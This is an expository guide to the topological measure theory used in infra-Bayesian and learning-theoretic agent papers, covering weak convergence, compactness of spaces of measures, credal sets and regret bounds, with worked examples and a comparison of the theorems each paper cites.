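# Learning topological measure theory for research on learning-theoretic agents: which books, which chapters, in what order

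## Background: agents, endless histories and measures on them

A learning-theoretic agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that starts out not knowing its environment, takes actions, receives observations and adjusts. One aim of Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda for AI alignment is to prove theorems about how such an agent will behave over time. Most of these theorems concern an agent that runs forever, which makes the mathematics harder. An endless run is one point in an uncountable space. A belief is a probability measure on that space, or a set of such measures, and the proofs depend on which measures count as close to each other. Topological measure theory studies measures on spaces that have a notion of nearness, so the proofs can use open sets, continuity and compactness.

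### From a policy and an environment to a measure

Gelb (2025), in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, uses the example of a bird choosing among three levers. At each step the bird picks an action from a finite set A (a lever), and a feeder returns an observation from a finite set O (seeds or no seeds). A finite sequence of action–observation pairs is a *history*, and an infinite one is a *destiny*. An *environment* μ maps a history and the next action to a probability distribution over observations. This distribution can depend on the whole history, but Gelb's feeder gives seeds with probability 0.9 for Lever 1, 0.5 for Lever 2 and 0.3 for Lever 3, regardless of what happened before. A *policy* π maps a history to a probability distribution over actions.

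The probability of a history is a product of factors taken alternately from the policy and the environment. For example, if the bird opens by flipping a fair coin between Levers 1 and 2, the history "Lever 1, no seeds" has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. These products give a probability to every *cylinder set*, the set of all destinies with a given beginning. Carathéodory's extension theorem then yields exactly one probability measure on destinies, written μ^π, that agrees with all the cylinder probabilities. Gelb cites Theorem 3.1 of Patrick Billingsley's *Probability and Measure* (1995) for the details, which is a different book from the Billingsley volume discussed below.

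The agent's score is a loss. Let L be 0 for seeds and 1 for no seeds, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, discount the future. The total loss of a destiny is

(1 − γ) · (L(o₀) + γL(o₁) + γ²L(o₂) + …),

where the factor 1 − γ keeps the total at or below 1. The *expected loss* of π is the average of this quantity under μ^π. *Regret* is the expected loss minus the smallest expected loss that any policy could achieve in the same environment. A bird that always steps on Lever 3 has expected loss 0.7. A bird that knew the feeder would stay on Lever 1 and have 0.1, so the regret of the Lever 3 policy is 0.6. A class of environments is *learnable*, in Gelb's definition, if one family of policies (one policy for each γ) drives the regret to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1.

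### Distances, compact spaces and Polish spaces

A *metric* gives each pair of points a distance that is symmetric, is zero only between a point and itself, and obeys the triangle inequality. The ordinary |x − y| on the real line is one. For destinies the usual choice is

d(h, h′) = γ^t,

where t is the first step at which h and h′ differ, counting from 0. With γ = 0.9, two destinies that agree at steps 0, 1 and 2 and part at step 3 lie 0.9³ = 0.729 apart. If they part only at step 50, the distance is about 0.005.

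Suppose this metric and the loss use the same γ. If two destinies first differ at step t, their total losses differ by at most (1 − γ)(γ^t + γ^(t+1) + …) = γ^t, which is the distance between them. So the total loss is a continuous function on the space of destinies.

A metric space is *compact* if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. The interval [0,1] is compact. The real line isn't, because 1, 2, 3, … runs off without settling. Destinies form a compact space as long as A and O are finite, and the reason is a pigeonhole argument. Given infinitely many destinies, infinitely many of them share a first pair; among those, infinitely many share a second pair, and so on, which lets one pick out a convergent subsequence. Gelb's *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* (2025) reaches the same result as Lemma 1 through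 Tychonoff's theorem, by which any product of compact spaces is compact. (In that proof the letter d several times stands for the time t, which can puzzle a careful reader.)

Now suppose an observation can be any whole number. Consider a sequence of destinies whose first observations are 1, 2, 3, and so on. Any two of them are at distance 1, so no subsequence converges and the space is not compact. It is still *Polish*, which means that it is separable and that its open sets come from some complete metric. A space is separable if some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point, and a metric is complete if every sequence whose terms eventually all get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. The real line is the standard example, with the fractions as the countable set. The complete metric need not be the usual one. In the open interval (0,1), the usual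 distance is not complete, because the terms of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … get arbitrarily close to one another but their limit, 0, is outside the interval. But the interval can be stretched over the whole line without changing which sets are open, and the stretched distance is complete. Every compact metric space is Polish, and papers on agents differ in which of the two properties they assume.

### Borel sets and the space of measures

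On a finite or countable set, a probability measure is a list of masses, one for each point. There are uncountably many destinies, so such a list may not determine the measure. If a bird flips its coin between Levers 1 and 2 at every step, the most likely pair at any step is "Lever 1, seeds", with probability 0.45. A history of n steps therefore has probability at most 0.45^n, and every single destiny has probability zero. We can't work out from these zeros which sets of destinies are likely.

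We have to assign probabilities to sets directly, but Betancourt (2023) explains in *Measure and Probability on General Spaces* that on many uncountable spaces no useful measure covers every subset consistently. We therefore define the measure only on a *σ-algebra*, a family of subsets closed under complements and under countable unions and intersections. In a metric space, the natural σ-algebra is the one generated by the open sets, and its members are called *Borel sets*. The destinies that begin with "Lever 1, seeds" form an open ball, which is a Borel set. The destinies in which seeds arrive infinitely often also form a Borel set. For each n, the destinies with seeds at some step after n form a countable union of cylinder sets, and the event is the intersection of these unions over all n.

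ΔX is the set of Borel probability measures on X. When X has just two points, red and black, ΔX is a copy of the interval [0,1], where each number is the probability of red. For larger X, we have to choose a definition of convergence for measures. Measures μₙ *converge weakly* to μ if the expectation of f under μₙ tends to its expectation under μ for every bounded continuous function f.

Point masses show how little weak convergence requires. The point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … converge weakly to the point mass at 1, because the expectation of f under a point mass at x is f(x), and for continuous f the values f(0.9), f(0.99), f(0.999), … tend to f(1). But the event "the point is exactly 1" has probability 0 throughout the sequence and probability 1 in the limit. The total variation distance to the limit, which compares probabilities event by event, therefore stays at 1, while the Kantorovich–Rubinstein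 distance shrinks with the gap, from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001. *Convergence of Probability Measures* (Billingsley, 1999) gives the exact condition. Weak convergence guarantees convergence of the probability of a set A only if the boundary of A has probability zero under the limit. The boundary of {1} is the point 1 itself, which has probability 1 under the limit.

The leniency of weak convergence is about right for an agent. If the nth destiny in a sequence follows h for n steps and then diverges from it, the point masses on these destinies converge weakly to the point mass on h as n grows. An agent that predicts well for longer and longer stretches therefore counts as approaching the truth, even if its predictions fail much later.

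A *kernel* is a measurable map from the points of one space to probability measures on another. Gelb's feeder is a kernel from levers to observations, and it sends Lever 1 to the distribution (0.9, 0.1). For a fixed environment, the map from a policy π to the measure μ^π is also a kernel.

### Credal sets and infra-Bayesianism

A *credal set* is a closed, convex set of probability measures. The idea is much older than the agent papers. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025) credits it to Isaac Levi and Peter Walley, who worked on imprecise probability.

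An urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and at most 25 are red. There are 26 possible compositions, so the probability of drawing red is one of 0, 0.01, …, 0.25. Someone with no grounds for weighting these compositions should also admit any mixture of them, and the mixtures fill the interval from 0 to 0.25, which is the credal set. The *lower probability* of red is 0 and the upper probability is 0.25. For black they are 0.75 and 1. The two lower probabilities add up to 0.75, and the gap of 0.25 from 1 measures how much the belief leaves undetermined.

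Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which either at most 25 or at least 75 are red. The possible probabilities of drawing red form a set in two pieces, which is not convex because an even mixture of 0.25 and 0.75 gives 0.5, which is in neither piece. Adding the mixtures to the set doesn't change the worst case an agent plans for, because the expectation under a mixture never falls outside the range of expectations under the distributions being mixed.

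Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision built on such sets. It is motivated by a weakness in the Bayesian theory, whose main guarantees require that the true environment be among the agent's hypotheses. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. An agent believes it is watching a coin with a fixed unknown bias, but the outcomes come in blocks: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. At the end of each long block, the agent gives probability close to 2/3 to the outcome that is about to stop appearing, and it keeps making this mistake forever. Failures of this type are hard to rule out because the real world contains the agent itself and much else that is too complex for it to model. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability measures, and the agent picks the policy with the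 highest worst-case expected value over the set. The agent can then believe that every second bit is 0 and hold no view about the rest.

Plain credal sets are too small a class once the agent must update on what it sees. Diffractor (the pen name of Alexander Appel) and Vanessa Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), show why with a fair coin and two possible environments. The agent sees the coin and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says; on heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has already decided to say "tails" if the coin lands tails.

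Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent ignores the tails branch, both answers have a worst case of 0 and it has no reason to prefer either. But the tails branch was worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With those amounts added back, saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.25. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5. The agent therefore says "tails", which matches the plan it would have made before the flip.

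So each measure must carry two extra numbers: a scale (here 1/2, the probability of the branch that happened) and a constant (the value already counted outside that branch). A scaled measure λμ with a constant b gives a function f the value λE_μ[f] + b. An *infradistribution* is a set of such pairs, subject to closure, convexity and a few other conditions, and a credal set is the special case with λ = 1 and b = 0. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a working agent built from these pairs for problems with finitely many outcomes. The program stores only the finitely many corner points of each set, which requires hardly any topology.

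The 2020 sequence now opens with a note advising newcomers not to learn the theory from it, because its notation is obsolete. The note recommends Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, whose five parts go from motivation and ordinary reinforcement learning through credal sets and decision processes to Newcomb's problem.

### What topology adds to measure theory

The need for topology is clearest in existence proofs. Suppose the bird has an infinite row of levers, and pulling lever n gives a loss of 1/n at every step. If every subset of the row is in the σ-algebra, every function on the row is measurable and every policy has a well-defined expected loss, but there is no best policy, because a better lever always lies further along. With finitely many actions and observations, a best policy exists. Gelb's *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*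 (2025) proves this using topology. The set of policies is compact, again by Tychonoff's theorem, expected loss is a continuous function on it, and a continuous function on a compact space attains its minimum.

Proving continuity takes most of the effort. Policies πₙ converge to π when, after each history, their action probabilities converge. If we cut the loss off after step N, only finitely many histories matter, and their probabilities converge because each is a finite product of convergent factors. Gelb handles the remaining tail with the dominated convergence theorem, though for a discounted loss we can also bound it directly by γ^(N+1), whatever the policy.

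Credal sets are required to be closed for the same reason. Suppose the belief about the urn allowed only probabilities of red strictly between 0 and 0.25. The value of a bet on black could then be arbitrarily close to 0.75 but never equal to it, so the set would have no worst measure. When X is a compact metric space, ΔX is compact under weak convergence. A closed subset of ΔX is therefore also compact, so it contains a worst measure for every continuous loss.

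Even the construction of the measure μ^π uses compactness. Carathéodory's theorem requires countable additivity on the cylinder sets, and finite additivity is enough to give it because cylinder sets are both open and compact. If one of them is a disjoint union of countably many others, finitely many of those already cover it and the rest are empty.

Billingsley opens with three theorems of this type for metric spaces. By Theorem 1.1, for every Borel set A and every ε > 0, there is a closed set inside A and an open set around A whose difference has probability less than ε. By Theorem 1.2, two probability measures are equal if they give the same expectation to every bounded, uniformly continuous function. The proof takes a closed set F and the function max(0, 1 − distance(x, F)/ε), which is 1 on F and falls to 0 at distance ε, and lets ε shrink to 0. By Theorem 1.3, every probability measure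 on a separable complete space has, for each ε > 0, a compact set with probability more than 1 − ε. Some arguments for compact spaces therefore still work in Polish spaces, outside a set of probability less than ε.

### The five books

The theorems behind all this are spread over five textbooks, which together come to around 3,400 pages.

- Billingsley's *Convergence of Probability Measures* (second edition, 1999) has 304 pages and addresses students who already know measure-theoretic probability and the topology of metric spaces.
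- Kechris (1995), in *Classical Descriptive Set Theory*, offers mathematicians, including those who only want to use the subject in their own field, a first course of 404 pages on the definable subsets of Polish spaces, and his *Corrections and Updates* (2026) belongs beside it on the desk.
- Cédric Villani's *Optimal Transport: Old and New* (2009), close to a thousand pages, is for graduate students and researchers in probability, analysis and geometry.
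- Charalambos Aliprantis and Kim Border wrote *Infinite Dimensional Analysis: A Hitchhiker's Guide* (third edition, 2006), about 700 pages, largely for economists who need functional analysis and set-valued maps.
- Vladimir Bogachev's *Measure Theory* (2007) fills two volumes and more than a thousand pages, starting at the level of a graduate course and ending with material for specialists.

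## What the agent papers use

Research papers on learning-theoretic agents use a small part of those 3,400 pages, and how much they use depends mostly on the space of outcomes. With finitely many outcomes, a credal set is a region of ordinary space, so linear algebra and some convex geometry are enough. On a compact metric space, such as the space of destinies, the proofs need weak convergence, but every sequence of measures still has a convergent subsequence. On a Polish space that is not compact, some sequences have none, so the proofs need extra conditions to guarantee one.

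The table compares six works. Appel wrote the chapters of the 2020 infra-Bayesian sequence that define infradistributions over compact metric spaces, and later extended the theory to Polish spaces. Gelb's 2025 introduction re-proves part of the compact theory for newcomers. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) bounds the regret of an agent whose hypotheses are credal sets. Aryal and colleagues built the working agent for finitely many outcomes. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies which of these learning problems a computer can solve in reasonable time.

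| | 2020 sequence | Polish extension | Gelb | Appel and Kosoy | Aryal and colleagues | Kosoy and Pathak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcomes* | compact metric | Polish | destinies (compact) | finite; compact in one application | finite | a ball (compact) |
| Legendre–Fenchel duality | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Jordan decomposition | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Zorn's lemma | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
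| Hahn–Banach separation | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Prokhorov's theorem | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Carathéodory's extension theorem | – | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Tychonoff's theorem | – | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Dominated convergence | – | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Stone–Weierstrass theorem | – | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Villani's Theorem 6.9 | – | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Heine–Cantor theorem | – | – | yes | yes | – | – |
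| Markov's inequality | – | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| Sion's minimax theorem | – | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Azuma's inequality | – | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Data-processing inequality | – | – | – | yes | – | – |
| John's ellipsoid theorem | – | – | – | yes | – | – |

The rows are theorems that the papers cite by name, excluding school inequalities such as Cauchy–Schwarz. The table covers the main text of the 2020 sequence, Aryal and colleagues, and Kosoy and Pathak. For the Polish extension it covers the proofs about distances and a later revision of the topology, and for Appel and Kosoy it covers the proofs as far as the first lemmas on Markov decision processes. A dash therefore does not rule out a use in a later appendix or in the separate proof posts of 2020.

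The selection favours foundational works and the newest ones with a proof or a program. It leaves out Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017), *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) and *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025). All six works belong to the infra-Bayesian programme, so the table doesn't show what other mathematical theories of agents use.

### Finite outcomes

The agent of Aryal and colleagues takes the least mathematics to understand. It faces decision problems without states, such as choosing between levers. The urn with at most 25 red balls in 100 shows why the corner points it stores are enough. If p is the probability of red, a bet that pays 1 on black is worth 1 − p, which falls linearly from 1 to 0.75 as p goes from 0 to 0.25. A linear function on an interval has its minimum at an endpoint, so it is enough to store 0 and 0.25. On a polygon, the minimum is at a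 corner.

A credal set over finitely many outcomes can have infinitely many extreme points. For example, the distributions over three colours form a triangle, and a disc inside it is a credal set in which every point on the rim is extreme. Aryal and colleagues avoid such sets by limiting how the program builds a belief. It starts from single measures, and can then average two beliefs with fixed weights or leave open which of the two is right. If the two beliefs have 3 and 4 extreme points, the average has at most 12 and the open alternative at most 7.

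The update rule also creates no new corners, because it is linear. Take an urn with three colours and two measures, one with masses 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on red, black and white, the other with 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Both have the constant 0. The agent learns that the ball isn't white, and its plan would have earned 0.4 on white. The update removes the mass on white and adds 0.4 times that mass to the constant, so the constants become 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The midpoint of the two original measures has masses 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. It updates to 0.3 and 0.4 with the constant 0.12, which is the midpoint of the two updated measures. Straight lines stay straight, so the program can update only the corners. The final rescaling shifts and stretches all the points by the same amounts, so it creates no corners either.

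A reader needs linear algebra for this, and the fact that a compact convex set in finite-dimensional space consists of the mixtures of its extreme points. The books Aryal and colleagues cite are Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning and the works of Levi and Walley on imprecise probability, which are different in kind from the five books.

### Compact classes of hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy assume a finite set of outcomes for most of their results but allow infinitely many hypotheses. A hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to each action. In each round, nature can pick any distribution from the set, based on everything that has happened so far. Regret compares the agent's total reward over T rounds with T times the best worst-case reward that the true hypothesis allows.

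To learn, the agent must tell hypotheses apart, and Appel and Kosoy measure how far apart they are with the Hellinger distance. For finitely many outcomes its square is

D² = 1 − Σ √(μ(o)·ν(o)).

The bird's first two levers give seeds with probability 0.9 and 0.5. The sum is √0.45 + √0.05 = 0.894, so the squared Hellinger distance is 1 − 0.894 = 0.106 and the distance is about 0.33. Their total variation distance is 0.4. On a finite set, a sequence converges in either distance exactly when it converges weakly. This can fail on an infinite set. For example, the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … converge weakly to the point mass at 1, but each is at Hellinger distance 1 from it, the largest possible.

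The learning algorithm works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true and the odds are far from its credal set, its bettor gains wealth on average. No bettor can hold more than the total wealth, so the odds can't stay far from the true credal set for long. For a finite class of N hypotheses, the sum over all rounds of the squared Hellinger distance from the odds to the true credal set is below ln(2N/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 12.2, however many rounds there are.

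An agent whose predictions stay close to the true credal set can still overestimate its reward forever. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 on some arm, the arm actually yields 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction lies within the credal set, so its distance is zero, but it is always too high. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor who profits from overestimates. Azuma's inequality, which bounds how far a running total of fair bets gets from zero, then limits the total overestimate to a multiple of √T.

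For an infinite class, they pick finitely many hypotheses that come within ε of all the others, enlarge the credal sets of each to include everything within ε, and run the market on the enlarged hypotheses. "Within ε" here means Hausdorff distance between credal sets. If actions and outcomes are both finite, such a finite cover always exists, because the closed subsets of a compact space themselves form a compact space. (The printed definition of the dimension of a class lacks a logarithm. It divides the covering number by ln(1/ε), and the later formulas need the logarithm of the covering number there.)

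The papers use Sion's minimax theorem twice. It gives conditions under which the order of a minimum and a maximum doesn't matter. Suppose one player hides a coin heads or tails up and the other guesses which. Whoever has to commit first and openly loses. If both can commit to a probability instead, the guesser has an even chance in either order. Sion's theorem applies when the payoff is continuous, convex in the minimising player's choice and concave in the maximising player's, and both players choose from convex sets, at least one of which is compact. Slightly weaker conditions also suffice.

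Appel and Kosoy use the swap to bound the decision-estimation coefficient, a quantity from Foster and colleagues that measures how much regret an agent must risk against hypotheses its data can't yet separate from its current estimate. The agent chooses a distribution over actions, and an adversary responds with a distribution over hypotheses. After the swap, the adversary chooses first. The agent can then draw a hypothesis from the adversary's distribution and play the best action for it, and the regret of this strategy bounds the coefficient. The theorem requires a compact set. Appel and Kosoy justify this in one sentence, saying that the distributions over actions and over hypotheses form compact spaces because the actions and hypotheses do. This is the compactness of ΔX, but they don't name a theorem or cite a book for it.

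Their second application, to Markov decision processes, has infinitely many outcomes because a reward can be any number between 0 and 1. Replacing each reward r with a random reward that equals 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise makes the Hellinger distance usable again. For example, the distance between a guaranteed reward of 0.9 and a guaranteed reward of 0.99 is 1 before the replacement and 0.16 after it.

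The lemmas for this application are the most topological part of the paper. Lemma 11 shows that if a function of two variables on compact spaces is continuous, its maximum over the first variable is continuous in the second. The proof uses the Heine–Cantor theorem, which says that a continuous function on a compact metric space is uniformly continuous. The lemma is a special case of Berge's maximum theorem, which is about correspondences, but Appel and Kosoy prove what they need in half a page. Lemma 13 shows that certain values vary continuously with the policy. The key step is that the measures on trajectories converge, and so the expectations of a continuous function converge too. This is weak convergence, though the paper doesn't use the term. Lemma 14 concerns a map from each policy to a set of policies, the kind of map studied in fixed-point theorems such as Kakutani's.

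The "compact Polish" spaces in these lemmas are the same as compact metric spaces, so the paper stays within the compact theory, even though the word "Polish" might suggest the hardest of the three levels. None of its 27 references is one of the five books. The closest to textbooks are *Bandit Algorithms* by Lattimore and Szepesvári (2020) and *Introduction to Imprecise Probabilities* by Augustin and colleagues (2014).

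### Outcomes in a ball

In the robust-bandits paper of October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak solve a problem in which both the arms and the outcomes range over Euclidean balls, although the title suggests finitely many arms. Because there are uncountably many outcomes and the definition of a credal set refers to the weak topology, the paper's assumptions place it with the compact theory.

Its proofs hardly show it. A hypothesis fixes some linear equations that link the arm x to the mean of the outcome, and the credal set for x contains every distribution on the ball whose mean satisfies them. This set is closed because the coordinates of an outcome are bounded continuous functions on the ball, so when distributions converge weakly, their means converge. The allowed means form a closed set, so the limit's mean is allowed too. After that check, the proofs can use means instead of measures, because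 the reward is linear in the outcome and its expectation depends only on the mean. The worst case over a set of measures then becomes a minimum over a slice of a ball.

The paper's first learner also works with means. It plays the same arm n times, averages the outcomes, and records its information about the equations in an ellipsoid, which it enlarges when an average falls outside. Averaging leaves an error of about 1/√n. The regret is of order n + T/√n, up to logarithms, and n = T^(2/3) balances the two terms. For a million rounds, that means blocks of 10,000. A refined learner runs in polynomial time and reduces the regret to about √T, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

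One condition in the definition concerns rates of change, although it looks topological. Suppose the outcomes fill the unit disc, the arm is a number x between −1 and 1, and the mean's first coordinate equals x. The allowed means then form a vertical chord of the disc. If the reward is the second coordinate, the worst case is −√(1 − x²), which is 0 at x = 1 and −0.14 at x = 0.99. An error of 0.01 in the arm therefore changes the worst-case reward by fourteen times as much, and this ratio grows without limit as x approaches 1.

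Kosoy and Pathak exclude such hypotheses with a transversality condition from Kosoy's 2024 paper. For some fixed S > 0, any point that satisfies the equations but lies outside the outcome set must have a distance to that set of at least S times its distance to the allowed means. In the example, at x = 1, the point (1, 0.1) lies 0.005 from the disc and 0.1 from the only allowed mean. The ratio is 0.05, and it tends to 0 as such points approach the disc, so no S works. Under the condition, a small error in the equations reduces the reward by at most a fixed multiple of that error.

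A smoothed adversary may choose only distributions whose density with respect to a fixed measure ν is at most 1/σ. In a one-line remark on related work, Kosoy and Pathak state without proof that these distributions form a credal set. Convexity is immediate, but the proof of closedness uses material from the opening chapter of *Convergence of Probability Measures*. Suppose such distributions μₙ converge weakly to μ. On an open set G, μ(G) is at most the lower limit of the μₙ(G), and so at most ν(G)/σ. By the first of the three Billingsley theorems, any Borel set is contained in an open set with barely more ν-mass, so the bound extends to all Borel sets. The limit therefore has a density of at most 1/σ.

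Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* introduced this family of problems. Appel and Kosoy restate its linear case with finite sets of actions and outcomes and borrow two geometric lemmas from it. The lemmas bound the distance to a credal set by a multiple of the distance to the flat space that cuts it out. Their proof reduces the regret's dependence on the dimension Z of the hypothesis space from Z² to Z, using John's theorem on approximating convex bodies by ellipsoids. Readers therefore need much the same preparation for the 2024 paper as for its two successors. *Ambiguous Online Learning* is less closely related, because its hypotheses allow sets of labels where the bandit papers have sets of measures.

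### The compact theory of infradistributions

The bandit papers take credal sets as given. The 2020 sequence uses more functional analysis because it establishes what kind of object a belief is. Its central tool is Legendre–Fenchel duality, which translates between a set of measures and the worst-case values the set assigns to payoffs.

The urn shows the translation in both directions. A bet that pays r on red and k on black has the worst-case value min(k, 0.25r + 0.75k), the smaller of its values at the two corners. This function of r and k is concave because it is a minimum of linear functions. The set can also be recovered from the worst-case values. A bet that pays 1 on black and 0 on red is worth 0.75, so every admissible p satisfies 1 − p ≥ 0.75. A bet that pays 1 on red and 0 on black is worth 0, so p ≥ 0. Together these bounds give the interval from 0 to 0.25.

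On an infinite compact space, continuous functions take the place of bets, and the argument requires that every continuous linear functional on them come from a signed measure. This is the Riesz representation theorem, which Appel assumes as well known. The Jordan decomposition splits a signed measure into a positive and a negative part, which the definition of an infradistribution treats differently. Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, guarantees that each closed set of scaled measures with constants has minimal points, and that every other point lies above one of them. Only the minimal points affect worst-case values. In the finite case, they correspond to the corner points in the program of Aryal and colleagues.

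Gelb's proofs need less background because they cover only credal sets. They use Tychonoff's theorem to show that the space of destinies is compact, the Heine–Cantor theorem to control payoffs that change with the policy, and Hausdorff distance to state that a credal set varies continuously with the policy. Gelb also cites Theorem 6.9 of Villani's book on optimal transport, which links distances between measures to weak convergence, but readers don't need that book to follow the proof. Gelb proves the required direction directly for compact spaces, using only the fact that Lipschitz functions approximate every continuous function. The reference for this fact is the chapter on the Stone–Weierstrass theorem in Carothers's *Real Analysis*.

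### Polish spaces

Some plausible statements fail without compactness. For example, when the outcomes are the whole numbers, one rule assigns each bounded payoff f the lower limit of f(0), f(1), f(2), …. This rule is concave, its value never falls when the payoff rises, and its value never changes by more than the payoff does. On a compact space, any rule with these properties that assigns 0 to the zero payoff is a worst-case expectation over scaled measures with constants, but this rule on the whole numbers is not.

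To see why, let fₙ be 0 on the numbers up to n and 1 on all later ones. The rule assigns 1 to every fₙ. But any measure has nearly all its mass on some finite stretch of numbers, so the expectation of fₙ under it tends to 0 as n grows. The rule assigns 0 to the zero function, so a set that represented the rule would have to contain measures whose constants come arbitrarily close to 0. For such a measure, the value of fₙ eventually drops well below 1, which contradicts the rule. This example can't arise on a compact space because, by Dini's theorem, continuous functions that decrease to 0 at every point of such a space do so uniformly.

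Appel's first proof of the duality on Polish spaces missed this case. The corrected version adds a continuity condition. It uses an unusual topology on the bounded continuous functions, in which functions converge if they have a common bound and converge uniformly on each compact set. Prokhorov's theorem also uses compact sets. By that theorem, a family of measures on a Polish space is tight exactly when every sequence in the family has a convergent subsequence. Appel proves a counterpart for infradistributions, where one compact set must account for nearly all of the value that each infradistribution in the family gives to any payoff within fixed bounds.

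The Hahn–Banach theorem supplies separating hyperplanes in infinite-dimensional spaces. Appel uses it to compare two distances between infradistributions, one based on their values on Lipschitz payoffs and the other on the Hausdorff distance between the sets, and finds that they agree within a factor of 2. The citations at this level are also harder to follow up. For one density result, Appel cites an answer on MathOverflow, a question site for research mathematicians, and for the unusual topology he had to search through functional-analysis papers from the 1980s.

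### Which theorems recur

Thirteen of the sixteen theorems in the table appear in only one column. The other three, Legendre–Fenchel duality, the Heine–Cantor theorem and Markov's inequality, appear in two each. A student who set out to learn every theorem listed would encounter most of them only once.

The ideas that recur usually appear without a name. Weak convergence is used in every work except the finite agent. Gelb's worst-case measures and Appel and Kosoy's minimax argument both depend on the compactness of ΔX. In the 2020 sequence, that compactness is why bounding the scales of the minimal points is enough to keep those points in a compact set. The proofs repeatedly use the fact that a continuous function on a compact space attains its minimum. Three of the six works also use Hausdorff distance. All of this belongs to the compact metric theory and would fit into a few chapters.

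The recent research papers need less topology than Appel's two foundational works. The gap is probably wider than the table shows, because the table omits the proof posts of 2020. The recent papers need less because they bound regret rather than define beliefs, and for that purpose they can assume finite outcomes or linear rewards. The older theory has not become simpler. Gelb's proofs are as recent as the regret bounds but use more topology, because they explain that theory.

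The newer papers also use Azuma's inequality, Hellinger distance, covering numbers and ellipsoids. These come from statistics, learning theory and convex geometry, and *Bandit Algorithms* is a more suitable reference for them than most of the five books. None of the sixteen theorems belongs to descriptive set theory, the subject of Kechris's book.

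## Weak convergence and compactness: Billingsley, Bogachev and shorter routes

Appel and Kosoy need the set of distributions over a compact space to be compact when they swap a minimum and a maximum, and they take this for granted. Most of the compact theory depends on the theorem behind that step. If X is a compact metric space, then ΔX, the set of probability measures on X, is compact and metrizable under weak convergence. In other words, some metric on ΔX describes weak convergence, and every sequence in ΔX has a subsequence that converges weakly to a measure in ΔX. Conversely, *The narrow topology on the set of Borel probability measures* (Bell, 2015) shows that X is compact whenever ΔX is compact and metrizable, because the point masses form a closed copy of X inside ΔX.

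Textbooks and lecture notes prove the theorem in at least three ways. Each proof first finds a subsequence along which a list of numbers converges, either probabilities of histories, probabilities of closed sets or expectations of continuous functions. The harder step is to show that the limits come from a probability measure, and this step uses the compactness of X.

### Destinies, one history at a time

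If actions and observations are finite, the proof needs very little machinery. Let μ₁, μ₂, … be any sequence of probability measures on destinies.

1. There are countably many histories, so we can list them as h₁, h₂, …. The probabilities of h₁ under the μₙ lie between 0 and 1, so they converge along some subsequence. Within it we choose a further subsequence along which the probabilities of h₂ converge, and so on. The diagonal sequence takes its kth term from the kth subsequence, and along it the probability of every history h converges to some limit p(h).
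2. The probability of a history is the sum of the probabilities of its one-step continuations. There are finitely many continuations, so the limits p(h) add up in the same way.
3. So p is additive on finite unions of cylinder sets. Because these are compact, p extends to a measure μ on all Borel sets, as the cylinder probabilities did in the construction of μ^π. Gigli's *Pills of measure theory on Polish spaces* (2025) contains a short proof of the extension criterion.
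4. Let f be a continuous function of the destiny. For any ε there is a T such that f changes by less than ε between destinies that share their first T pairs. We can therefore replace f with a function of the first T pairs, whose expectation is a finite sum of history probabilities and so converges. For the discounted loss with γ = 0.9, T = 44 keeps the error below 0.01.

We can define the metric as the sum over k of 2⁻ᵏ|μ(hₖ) − ν(hₖ)|. The whole argument fits on a page and uses only convergent sequences of numbers and one extension theorem.

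Step 2 fails if there are infinitely many observations. Suppose the first observation under μₙ is n with probability 1. Then the probability of each one-step history tends to 0 as n grows, but the limits would have to sum to 1 to define a probability measure.

After this proof, a reader can check whether a belief about destinies is a closed set. Tausk (2024), in *Weak\* Topology for the Space of Finite Measures on a Topological Space*, proves that the probability of a Borel set B depends continuously on the measure exactly when B is both open and closed. Cylinder sets are both, so a belief that consists of conditions such as "this history has probability at most 0.3" is closed and therefore compact. The condition "seeds arrive infinitely often, with probability 1" does not define a closed set. If a bird gets no seeds for n steps and seeds at every step after that, the point mass on that destiny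 satisfies the condition. But as n grows, these point masses converge to the point mass on a destiny without any seeds, which violates it.

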